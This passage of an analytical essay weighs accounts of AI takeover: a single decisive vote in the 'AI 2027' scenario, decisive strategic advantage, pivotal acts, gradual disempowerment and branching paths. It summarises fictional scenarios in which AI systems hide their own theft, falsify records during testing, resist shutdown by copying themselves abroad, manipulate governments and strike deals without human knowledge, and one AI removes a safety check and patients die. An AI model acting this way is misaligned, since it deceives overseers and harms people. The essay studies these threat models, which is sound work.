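
The best reply is that these later chances were worse. The evidence against Agent-4 came from an older model and from human researchers, and Agent-4 did not want the committee to have it. By November, Agent-5 was choosing much of what the committee saw. The October vote may have been the last important decision that people made using evidence the system had not arranged for them. That is a good reason to give the vote special weight, but it does not show that the vote settled the outcome.

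### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom gave an older version of the argument in 2014, in which nobody votes and the crucial event is one project getting far enough ahead to dominate the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which sets out to refute him, reconstructs his reasoning in steps. If machines have low "recalcitrance" (Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent), a system that works on improving itself will get better at doing so, and its intelligence will rise rapidly. That gives it a decisive strategic advantage, and its goals then determine what happens to everyone else. The paper objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, which makes it hard to say how much a system would need to gain that advantage.

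In the comments of Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano tried to estimate how large an economic advantage would be enough. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times more productive, and would have only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times more productive. He thought governments would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to lose a fight with it. But he allowed that if the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

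Kokotajlo considered the same question in terms of lead time. He supposed that a technological lead of about 30 years was enough to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution. If AI changes the world 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew part of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in years. If a company has 30 ideas that its competitors lack, and they discover 10 ideas a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 secret ideas, which is hard if most of its progress comes from published work that everyone can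 use. Leads in time therefore tend to shrink as progress speeds up, unless the leader makes much of that progress itself and keeps it secret. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage.

*AI 2027* meets this condition better than most real industries would. OpenBrain makes its discoveries in-house with its own AI, and by September 2027 DeepCent has lost its last spy there. DeepCent's AI speeds up its research tenfold, so in the two months it needs to catch up, it makes about 20 months of ordinary progress in algorithms. Whether that gap is decisive depends on what 20 months of progress would allow, and history gives little guidance.

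Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation before it could give its owner a decisive military advantage. *AI 2027* suggests that this might be done with a few thousand underwater drones that follow enemy submarines and attack them all at once. Agent-5 never has to fight such a war. Kokotajlo had written in his review that he imagined an AI taking over its own company, which would then take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than in battle. This is close to what happens in the race ending, and it partly answers Christiano, because a system that governments trust doesn't need to be richer than they are.

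Both sides of the Oversight Committee rely on the idea of a decisive advantage. The majority fears that China will gain one. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* raises the same concern, predicting that superintelligence will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage. The minority fears that the AI itself will hold the advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise warns that AI systems will probably have their own goals, so a country that seeks a decisive advantage through AI may be following a fundamentally flawed strategy.

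*The Manhattan Trap* turns this into a dilemma for people who want to race. If AI spreads slowly through economies, as industrial machinery did, the leading country may not gain a decisive military advantage, and the case for racing is weak. If a single system would be powerful enough to provide that advantage, racing to build it is extremely dangerous. This is a strong argument against the committee's majority, but not against the single-decision view, because a vote can be a mistake and still settle the outcome.

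### The pivotal act

In Yudkowsky's version, danger remains even if one group builds an artificial general intelligence that does what people want, because other groups can soon build their own, and any of these might be misaligned. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* explains that somebody may therefore have to prevent further systems from being built, and that the first AI might be able to do it. Yudkowsky calls such an action a *pivotal act*, meaning one that settles the outcome in humanity's favour or makes a good outcome drastically more likely.

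People who use the term "pivotal act" apply it strictly. Raising the chance of a good future from 50% to 51% would be extremely valuable but wouldn't count, because a pivotal act is supposed to change the situation altogether. It doesn't have to end the danger by itself. An AI running copies of fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify, because the researchers could then work on alignment without hurrying, even though they might still fail. A common example, which some people offer as a joke and others seriously, is an AI destroying the specialised computer chips that every other project needs.

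A vote to stop using Agent-4 would probably not count as a pivotal act, because DeepCent would still be two months behind, with a misaligned system on the way. For someone who shares Yudkowsky's view, the wrong choice can therefore lose everything, but the right one only gives people some time, which they must then use well. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is consistent with this, since the committee's members have to do a great deal more after they vote.

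*Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) accepts that AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe system eventually if the world allows it. It rejects the conclusion that the first successful company should shut the others down by force. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches general intelligence, and it can show these to influential outsiders who previously saw no danger. Governments could then regulate the technology with broad support. The essay does not oppose emergency equipment for disabling runaway AI, but it argues that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build it.

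The essay also argues that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A company that plans to disable its competitors gives them reason to fear it and to hurry, and its own staff will feel pressure to act quickly once they are able to. If this is right, belief in a single decisive action can help produce the race that makes such an action seem necessary. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* recommends dropping the term "pivotal act" altogether. The commenter thinks it draws an artificial line between actions that differ only in degree, and encourages people to look for heroic solutions when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

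These are good objections to a company planning to act alone, but they are weaker against the underlying claim that the danger lasts as long as anyone can still build a misaligned system. Regulation would also have to deal with that danger for as long as it lasted.

### Whether the vote only registers earlier choices

A sceptic could accept the whole story of Agent-4 and still deny that the committee's vote decides anything. On this view, earlier choices about secrecy, security and reliance on AI have already made a vote to continue likely by October 2027, and the vote merely reflects those choices.

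In *AI 2027*, several earlier developments make it harder for the committee to choose to stop. OpenBrain keeps its best models secret, so the public and most of Congress first hear about Agent-4 from a newspaper. In May the company sidelines or fires employees with AI safety sympathies because it fears they might become whistleblowers, which leaves fewer people inside to argue for stopping. OpenBrain's weak security lets China steal Agent-2 in February, and the theft helps DeepCent get close enough to frighten the committee. By June most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully, so giving up the best AI means giving up most of the research.

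Defenders of the single-decision view can reply that although the vote depends on earlier choices, people could still undo those choices until the vote. OpenBrain still has Agent-3 and could go back to it. The government and the company have already agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres. The leak has ended the worst of the secrecy, and the committee could bring in outside experts the next day.

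The reply works well for reliance and secrecy but poorly for security, because nobody can take back a stolen model. It also implies that if a choice remains open for as long as people can reverse it, the vote itself remained open until December, and the President's refusal of a pause was arguably as decisive as anything the committee did.

The objection is more convincing as a claim about difficulty. None of the earlier choices made it impossible to stop, but each made stopping harder. In January 2027, before the theft and before Agent-4 existed, OpenBrain could have slowed down and lost some revenue and part of a comfortable lead. By October, slowing down seemed to put the country's security at risk, and only four of the ten committee members in the race ending were willing to do it. The vote still mattered, because two more members could have changed the result, but a different result would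 have been easier to get in January.

The AI Futures Project now recommends acting sooner, through the slowdown in *AI 2040*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, in that plan the American and Chinese governments ban runaway intelligence explosions while "keeping the whole thing reversible". The plan still depends on a few leaders making a very large decision, but they make it before any company has a system like Agent-4, and they can correct it later.

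## The view that control is lost gradually

A plan to slow down early, such as *AI 2040*, relies on governments to see the danger and act on it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments will remain able to do both, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, without claiming that these systems are just. People influence them deliberately, by voting, campaigning and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to keep running. A factory owner needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law. Whoever is in charge therefore has to keep many people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even without caring about them.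 This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

If AI can replace people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. People cannot strike at a company that does not employ them, and customers with little money have little effect on what companies make. AI would also act on existing incentives more effectively, including harmful ones. For example, a betting company that profits from addicts could get much better at finding them.

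The argument only requires that things could get much worse. Some readers will object to its starting point because they think governments already serve mainly the rich, but even such governments usually run schools and hospitals.

### The economy

Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, often for higher pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in nearly all mental work at once, including any new jobs that appear.

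Economists describe this as a change from complements to substitutes. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people and machines would become substitutes once AI can do every essential task in production and research. Two invented economies show how much this change matters. In both, human work, L, stays at 100 while machine work, K, grows from 100 to 900, and wages equal what an extra unit of human work adds to output.

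- In the first economy, machines and people need each other, and output is KL/(K + L). It rises from 50 to 90 but can never pass 100, because people are the bottleneck. Labour's share of income rises from 50% to 90%.
- In the second, machines can do anything people do, and output is K + L. It rises from 200 to 1,000, and labour's share falls from 50% to 10%.

The second economy grows much faster, so a government might welcome the change. Real economies lie between these extremes, and Growiec and Prettner note that adding machines alone can produce growth even if machines aren't perfect substitutes for people.

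Firms may also switch to AI before it is clearly better than human workers. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a new doctor or engineer takes decades to raise and train. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it. Employers then find fewer good human candidates and turn to AI sooner.

At first people might lose only relative influence, living comfortably on a shrinking share of a growing economy. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land and energy until many people could no longer afford necessities.

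### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Customs, beliefs and stories spread when people adopt them and pass them on, and beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to lose followers. Human minds therefore roughly filter out harmful ideas. AI can now write stories, choose which ones people see and discuss them with readers. As AI does more of this, whether an idea spreads depends less on how it affects people.

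The filter has always worked poorly, as the history of destructive ideologies shows, so it is hard to say how much protection people would lose. The cultural part of the argument seems weaker than the economic part, where wages and profits can at least be measured. But culture affects whether people resist the other changes. If children grow up thinking it odd to want a human judge or doctor, human judges and doctors could disappear without any government abolishing them.

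### The state

States have usually needed their citizens' money and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to a *rentier state*, which is funded mainly by oil or another natural resource and so depends less on taxing its people. Such governments can often ignore the public. Soldiers and police also sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI could remove this old check on rulers.

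Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion, with $600 billion in wages and $400 billion in profits. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, which brings in $180 billion and $60 billion, so three-quarters of its revenue comes from wages. Twenty years later, AI has doubled national income to $2,000 billion. Wages have fallen to $300 billion, and the other $1,700 billion is profit, nearly all of it earned by AI firms. At the same tax rates, wages bring in $90 billion and profits $255 billion. Total revenue is 44% higher, but only about a quarter of it comes from wages.

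If the largest AI firm pays a third of the tax on profits, its departure would cost the government $85 billion a year, almost as much as the government would lose in wage tax if every worker in the country stopped working. The finance minister therefore has good reason to listen to that firm. The government also has less to gain financially from spending on people. Twenty years earlier, a training course that raised somebody's pay by $10,000 returned $3,000 a year in tax. If AI does the job instead, the course returns nothing, while a new power station for datacentres may pay for itself.

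Nobody in this country has lost the vote, and voting may be enough to protect people's interests. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet many democracies spend heavily on them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. These cases count against the claim that governments abandon people as soon as they stop needing their labour. However, Norway already had strong democratic institutions and still taxes its workers, and pensioners live among voters who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had to look after a whole population whose work it didn't need.

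### Why the losses reinforce each other

Societies often use one institution to correct another. When companies treat workers badly, voters can elect a government that regulates them, and when officials are corrupt, newspapers can expose them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this works poorly if AI weakens human influence everywhere at once. In the country above, voters who want to tax AI firms more heavily need a government that can stand up to those firms. They also need to hear the case for the tax, perhaps through news that the firms' own systems write and select.

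Attempts to correct one loss can also make people more dependent in another way. If the government replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, citizens come to rely on it for income just as it stops needing them for revenue. The payment may be an excellent policy, but it doesn't restore the bargaining power that came with work.

Influence can also spread in a helpful direction. A strong protest movement might win a tax that gives people a lasting share in AI firms, and that share would help pay for the next campaign. Whether losses or repairs spread faster is an empirical question, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the speed of either.

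### Accumulated harm and collapse

Kasirzadeh also describes many small changes that reinforce each other, but her account ends in a breakdown. She bases it on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another, and follows a disturbance through four steps:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. The effects spread along connections, for instance to other systems that use the model's output.
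3. They grow, either because each system builds on the last one's errors or because the effects circle back and repeat.
4. The whole system reaches a threshold, after which a small shock changes it abruptly, as a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

In her account, AI causes many such disturbances in different parts of society, and each leaves society less able to absorb the next. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. Her diagram of the process allows for partial recoveries, but the general trend is towards greater fragility.

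Kasirzadeh calls her scenario for 2040 "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of six harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for a basic income. The richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance makes people afraid to speak openly, and fake recordings are so common that people can no longer tell which documents are authentic.

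When the cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, people don't trust official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order. Countries that might have helped each other are busy with their own crises.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered. Her scenario makes a terrible crisis plausible, but gives less reason to expect that nobody could rebuild afterwards.

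The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could instead end in a stable order. Output might keep rising, with the electricity still on and no war, while people had no say in any of it. That would be AI takeover by entrenchment. Kasirzadeh's collapse, by contrast, might leave nobody in control, not even AI.

Some precautions against one outcome make the other worse. More reliable AI-run power grids and supply chains would reduce the risk of collapse, but they would also make people more dependent on those systems. A hospital that keeps its staff able to work without AI is safer in both respects, though it has to pay for skills it seldom uses. The warning signs also differ. Years of calm and prosperity should reassure someone who fears a collapse, but the early decades of a stable order without human influence would look the same.

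### Earlier versions of the argument

Much of this reasoning predates 2025. In 2019, *What failure looks like* explained how AI could serve people badly while appearing to serve them well. The problem with reported crime figures could appear almost anywhere. It is easier to make AI persuade people than to make it help them find out what is true, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live well. At first, people notice when a measure differs from what they want, and they improve it. As AI gets better at satisfying measures, and the world becomes harder to understand without AI's help, people correct the measures too slowly. Christiano expected well-informed people to disagree about whether things were going well, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

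The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario of gradual loss of control in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software to advise their managers and later replace the managers with it, because companies that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that can mine, build and generate power without human workers. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down. It eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

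Critch calls this kind of competition a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it continues in much the same way no matter who carries out its parts. If a manager resigns in protest, the company hires another, and if the company closes, a competitor takes its customers.

This story may not work if each company's AI faithfully serves its shareholders, since shareholders also need water. Perhaps each company adds only a little to the damage, as each boat does in overfishing, so none gains by stopping alone. But owners with loyal and very capable AI advisers ought to notice this and negotiate limits. So the story seems to work only if the AI is not entirely loyal or the owners can't make agreements that hold.

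Growiec argued in 2022 and 2023, and again with Prettner, that competition pushes companies to delegate even the decisions their managers would rather keep. Suppose a company takes ten days to make a decision, nine for analysis and one for a manager's approval. Skipping the approval saves 10% of the time. If AI does the analysis 100 times faster, the decision takes 1.09 days with approval and 0.09 days without it. A competitor that skips the approval is then about twelve times as fast, and its advantage grows as the AI improves.

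A slow human check can be worth the delay where mistakes are serious, but it may become a formality. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. A manager who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day is probably no more alert than those drivers. Official records of approvals could therefore overstate how much people still decide.

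Growiec and Prettner expect the resulting takeover to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. They also think AI systems might seize power in a conflict over resources, and that one system may eventually dominate the others. A single forecast can therefore include both gradual delegation and a decisive advantage.

### The handover debate of late 2026

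In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarised an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humans would and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a few days earlier that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

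Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that critics confuse government by AI with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

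The distinction between automating tasks and handing over control is fair, since an AI that designs drugs does not thereby run the health service. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence through the automation of particular tasks, even if nobody favours a handover. The distinction is also hard to apply when the task itself involves setting direction, such as advising ministers or choosing which research to pursue.

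Anthropic's work shows how quickly delegation can grow. Its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Hobbhahn (2026) writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Project leaders could produce such a rise through many separate choices, none of which would feel like a transfer of authority. Still, a company can delegate most of its programming and keep the important decisions. Amodei has said that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, though he did not say where the limit should be.

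The dispute is some evidence against the idea that people would give up control without noticing, because all three executives publicly rejected a handover. Amodei also complained that some chief executives repeat slogans about AI being "just a tool" without changing their products. If he is right, the gradual view can easily explain this, since a company can sincerely oppose a handover and still have to sell whatever its competitors sell.

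### Whether one actor could stop the process

The claim that no single actor could stop the process is most convincing for an ordinary company. If it keeps its human managers, it loses business to companies that don't, and the economy as a whole hardly changes. The company's decision is hardly pivotal, in the sense used for the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

A government, unlike a single company, can bind all the companies in its territory at once. A mill owner who stopped employing children might have gone bankrupt, but parliaments could ban child labour for every mill. Foreign competition limits this power, and *What failure looks like* predicts that countries that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. That is a serious problem for a small country, but less serious for the United States and China if the most capable AI comes from a handful of their companies, as it does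 in *AI 2027*. In that case, an agreement between the two would cover most of the AI that other countries depend on.

Growiec and Prettner doubt that restraint could last, because the temptation to exploit the unused technology would remain. Anything profitable that governments prohibit creates the same temptation, but prohibitions differ greatly in how well they work. Much depends on whether others can see a violation and respond in time.

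The claim therefore seems too strong for the early stages, when one or two governments could change the incentives for everyone. It becomes more plausible later, once capable AI is cheap and widespread and governments draw most of their revenue from it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process, which is easier to defend than saying that nobody could carry one out.

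### Whether owners and voters would step in

Many people find the gradual view hard to believe because they expect AI firms' shareholders and voters to act once they are harmed. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman gave a version of this objection that takes AI's abilities seriously. He thought a long period of partial disempowerment was unlikely because the halfway stages would be unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to align AI better and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they have already lost the power to undo such harms, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

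Shulman's objection works best if people can tell that something is wrong. Shareholders may see only rising profits. One who becomes worried can sell her shares, but the company will carry on under another owner. She may also need AI to explain what the company's AI is doing. Even if shareholders keep control, most people own few shares or none, so the result could be rule by a small group of human owners. That would be bad for nearly everyone else, but it would not be AI takeover.

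Voters have more reason to act on behalf of everyone, and American politics in 2026 partly tests whether they do. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in the November midterm elections. These people objected while they still had their jobs and their votes, which supports Jedlička's complaint that gradual accounts leave out resistance.

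But public opinion has not yet produced a strong federal law. Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, and expects some narrower measures to pass with support from both parties. A delay of a few years is normal in a democracy and usually does little lasting harm, but it matters more if voters are losing bargaining power in the meantime.

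The objection therefore depends on whether people feel the harm while they can still do something about it. In the country whose revenue came to depend on AI firms, voters would be better able to respond if wages fell early, when most tax still came from workers. If cheap goods and generous payments kept them comfortable for twenty years, they might not discover how little influence they had until they asked for something the government and the AI firms didn't want to give them.

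The twenty years in that example may be too long. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years, and roughly even odds if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He already thought in 2019 that the slow phase might be brief, so this is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. If he is right about the timing, AI could take control long before it had replaced most workers or changed where governments get their money. Gradual losses of control could still affect the outcome, because even a few years of delegation might leave officials more reliant on the systems they would need to shut down.

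## The view that there are many branches and reversals

Public resistance achieves little in either kind of account. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a leak causes an outcry, but the committee still votes to keep using Agent-4. In the gradual accounts, people mostly lose their influence before they try to defend it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks history makes such a weak response unlikely. He expects AI to provoke conflicts that could slow it down, speed it up or send different countries in different directions.

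Jedlička's main complaint about the gradual accounts is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only positive feedback, which amplifies a change, so that each loss makes the next more likely. Job losses weaken voters, for instance, and weak voters can't prevent further job losses. He says the accounts leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does by turning off the heating in a warm room. For example, job losses could anger voters while they still have power, and they might elect a government that restricts AI.

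The complaint is fair about emphasis but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that competition would displace those who resist. Their disagreement with Jedlička is mostly about how often resistance would succeed.

### How society could redirect AI

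Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. The first is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a technology, and even false beliefs can have large effects. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. If the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, politicians will still face demands to restrict AI. A false belief could also speed up AI development, for example if a government started a crash programme because it wrongly thought a rival was close to superintelligence.

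Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. Marx's prediction of conflict between workers and capitalists helped to inspire movements that tried to bring it about and others that opposed them. Jedlička imagines a similar division over AI. "AI-loyalists" would include AI companies' employees, their suppliers and anyone else whose income depends on the industry. "Anti-AI radicals" would include people who had lost their jobs or their independence to it. As early signs, he cites the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, hunger strikes outside AI companies and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He accepts that such protests are too small to halt AI, but notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

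This mechanism doesn't favour either side. If the radicals won, they might get jobs reserved for people, or a ban on some systems. If the loyalists won, they would have the money and the motive to make society more dependent on AI, so a political fight could end with less human control than before.

Early choices can also become hard to undo, as the choice of railway gauge did. Jedlička calls the lasting effects of such choices in AI "foundational imprints". A company's decisions about training data, or about which instructions a model should prioritize, may carry over into later models. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is even harder to undo because other people keep their copies. Small decisions therefore have large consequences, which supports the idea of many branches. But the more a choice is locked in, the less a later protest or election can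 change, which counts against the idea of reversals.

Differences between political systems could produce further branches. Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb job losses with less unrest because it has stronger social insurance and worker protections. The Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore doubts that every country will lose control in the same way at the same time. He thinks *AI 2027* may be more realistic in this respect because it includes an arms race and political conflict at home and abroad.

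Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that opt out to fall behind those that don't. Whether differences between countries last therefore depends partly on how much a cautious country loses. Its voters may accept slightly slower growth, but they probably won't accept losing the ability to defend the country.

The last mechanism concerns personal relationships. Jedlička describes a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. People who grow up with AI companions might later defend AI politically. Others might feel that AI was limiting their freedom and resist it, as teenagers sometimes resist parents who give too many orders. Psychologists call this *reactance*. The study shows that attachment can form quickly, but not that it would lead to a political movement, and Jedlička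 acknowledges that the evidence on long-term effects is still inconclusive.

### Social singularity

The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička separates the technical breakthrough from the social upheaval because the upheaval could come first, whereas many accounts treat them as one event. He uses *social singularity* to mean a rupture in society caused by people expecting advanced AI, whether or not that AI ever arrives.

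If most people in a country came to believe that AI would replace them within five years, they might stop taking out mortgages, go on strike, or elect a party that promises to close the largest datacentres, even if AI had so far replaced few of them. Jedlička reserves the term "social singularity" for a response strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so ordinary protest and slow regulation don't count.

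A forecast of superintelligence might prevent what it predicts. Jedlička also considers the opposite case, in which people ignore the warnings and the technology arrives anyway. An uprising might fail and strengthen the existing order for decades.

The AI Futures Project's call to delay superintelligence until 2040 is an attempt to get people to act on expectations. According to Axios, its researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. The call is only a proposal, so it doesn't meet Jedlička's definition of a social singularity, though it probably would if the United States and China adopted it. But that agreement would also be a single, very large decision by a few leaders, so a social singularity could lead to something like a single fork.

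Expectations can also weaken people's position, as when students stop training for professions they expect AI to take over. Widespread belief that AI is coming therefore does not guarantee resistance. People may organise if they think they can still change the outcome, but may simply prepare for it if they think it is inevitable.

### Three companies and an AI that resists shutdown

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. The scenario keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The smaller changes are that alignment is slightly easier, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI systems are better at manipulating people.

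In the first half of 2027, the companies hurry to sell their systems because they need revenue and investment to keep up with each other. Unemployment rises sharply. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medicine. To make the software faster, the AI removes a safety check it knows may prevent overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die. Protests break out in several states. Congress passes a bill that makes AI companies submit their most advanced models for government testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%.

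In September OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, as in *AI 2027*. Agent-4, which works on OpenBrain's security, has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and hiding the theft. In China, the copy allies with Deep-1, a misaligned system that already runs much of the leading Chinese company's research.

After the evidence leaks in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, which has a more trustworthy model called Elara-3. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 has altered its records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

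In the scenario, the danger continues after this choice, even though it is the right one, made in time, on the single-decision view. The Chinese company also stops using its copy of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent other copies of itself to servers around the world. In November it publishes its weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help their countries keep up. The United States threatens sanctions against any government that uses Agent-4, and promises to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that allow inspections. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin to use Agent-4 instead.

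In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. On Elara-3's advice, the United States retaliates against Iran but doesn't escalate. The two misaligned systems then offer Elara-3 to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, with Elara-3 managing the other quarter for the United States and its allies.

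The White House accepts. Governments sign a public arms control treaty and shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI for several months, which severely disrupts the economy. The three AIs design a new system to enforce both the treaty and their own agreement, which most governments know nothing about. People survive and eventually settle other planets, but they permanently lose most of space.

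### What more deciders change

Competitors make one company's choice less pivotal. Suppose that catastrophe follows if anyone keeps running a misaligned AI. For a company that knows its own system is misaligned and has no competitors, catastrophe is certain if it continues and impossible if it stops, so the pivotality of its decision is 100 percentage points.

With two competitors, each with a 30% chance of running a misaligned system that nobody detects, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, even if the first company stops. The pivotality of the first company's decision is now 49 points. Competitors may also help by containing the first company's AI. If their systems could do this 30% of the time, carrying on would lead to catastrophe 70% of the time, and the pivotality would fall to 19 points.

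The numbers are invented, but the scenario includes both effects. Elaris gives the government a trustworthy AI to use in place of Agent-4, while Deep-1 gives Agent-4 an ally. The scenario's author thinks competition raises both the chance that somebody builds an aligned AI and the chance that somebody builds a misaligned one, and is unsure which matters more.

Later decisions could still be very important. The American choice not to escalate in December may have prevented a world war, and by then it probably mattered more than the decision to shut down Agent-4. The author thinks the deal could also have collapsed, leading to a war and an attempted takeover, and wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because that was easier to model. Each of many branches can therefore matter a lot, and getting one right doesn't remove the risk at later ones.

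More branches don't necessarily give people more control either. The AIs negotiate the division of the universe among themselves, and the White House hears about it afterwards. To its author's surprise, the scenario also ends much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The author had borrowed the treaty-enforcing AI from that earlier scenario and says the resemblance may reflect a lack of imagination, so it may not show that different paths lead to similar outcomes.

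Kokotajlo, commenting for the AI Futures Project, calls it a flaw in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending. He finds the new scenario's upheavals and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Some readers were more sceptical. One, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2's threat works only if they prove they have the terrible weapons they have been hiding, and asked why other countries would sign the treaty without knowing how anyone would enforce it. Another doubted that four hospital deaths would get even a day of news coverage.

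These are good objections to the peaceful ending. They are weaker against the idea that shutting down one system might not be enough, because that idea assumes only that a capable AI has copied itself elsewhere.

### The Luddites and the limits of resistance

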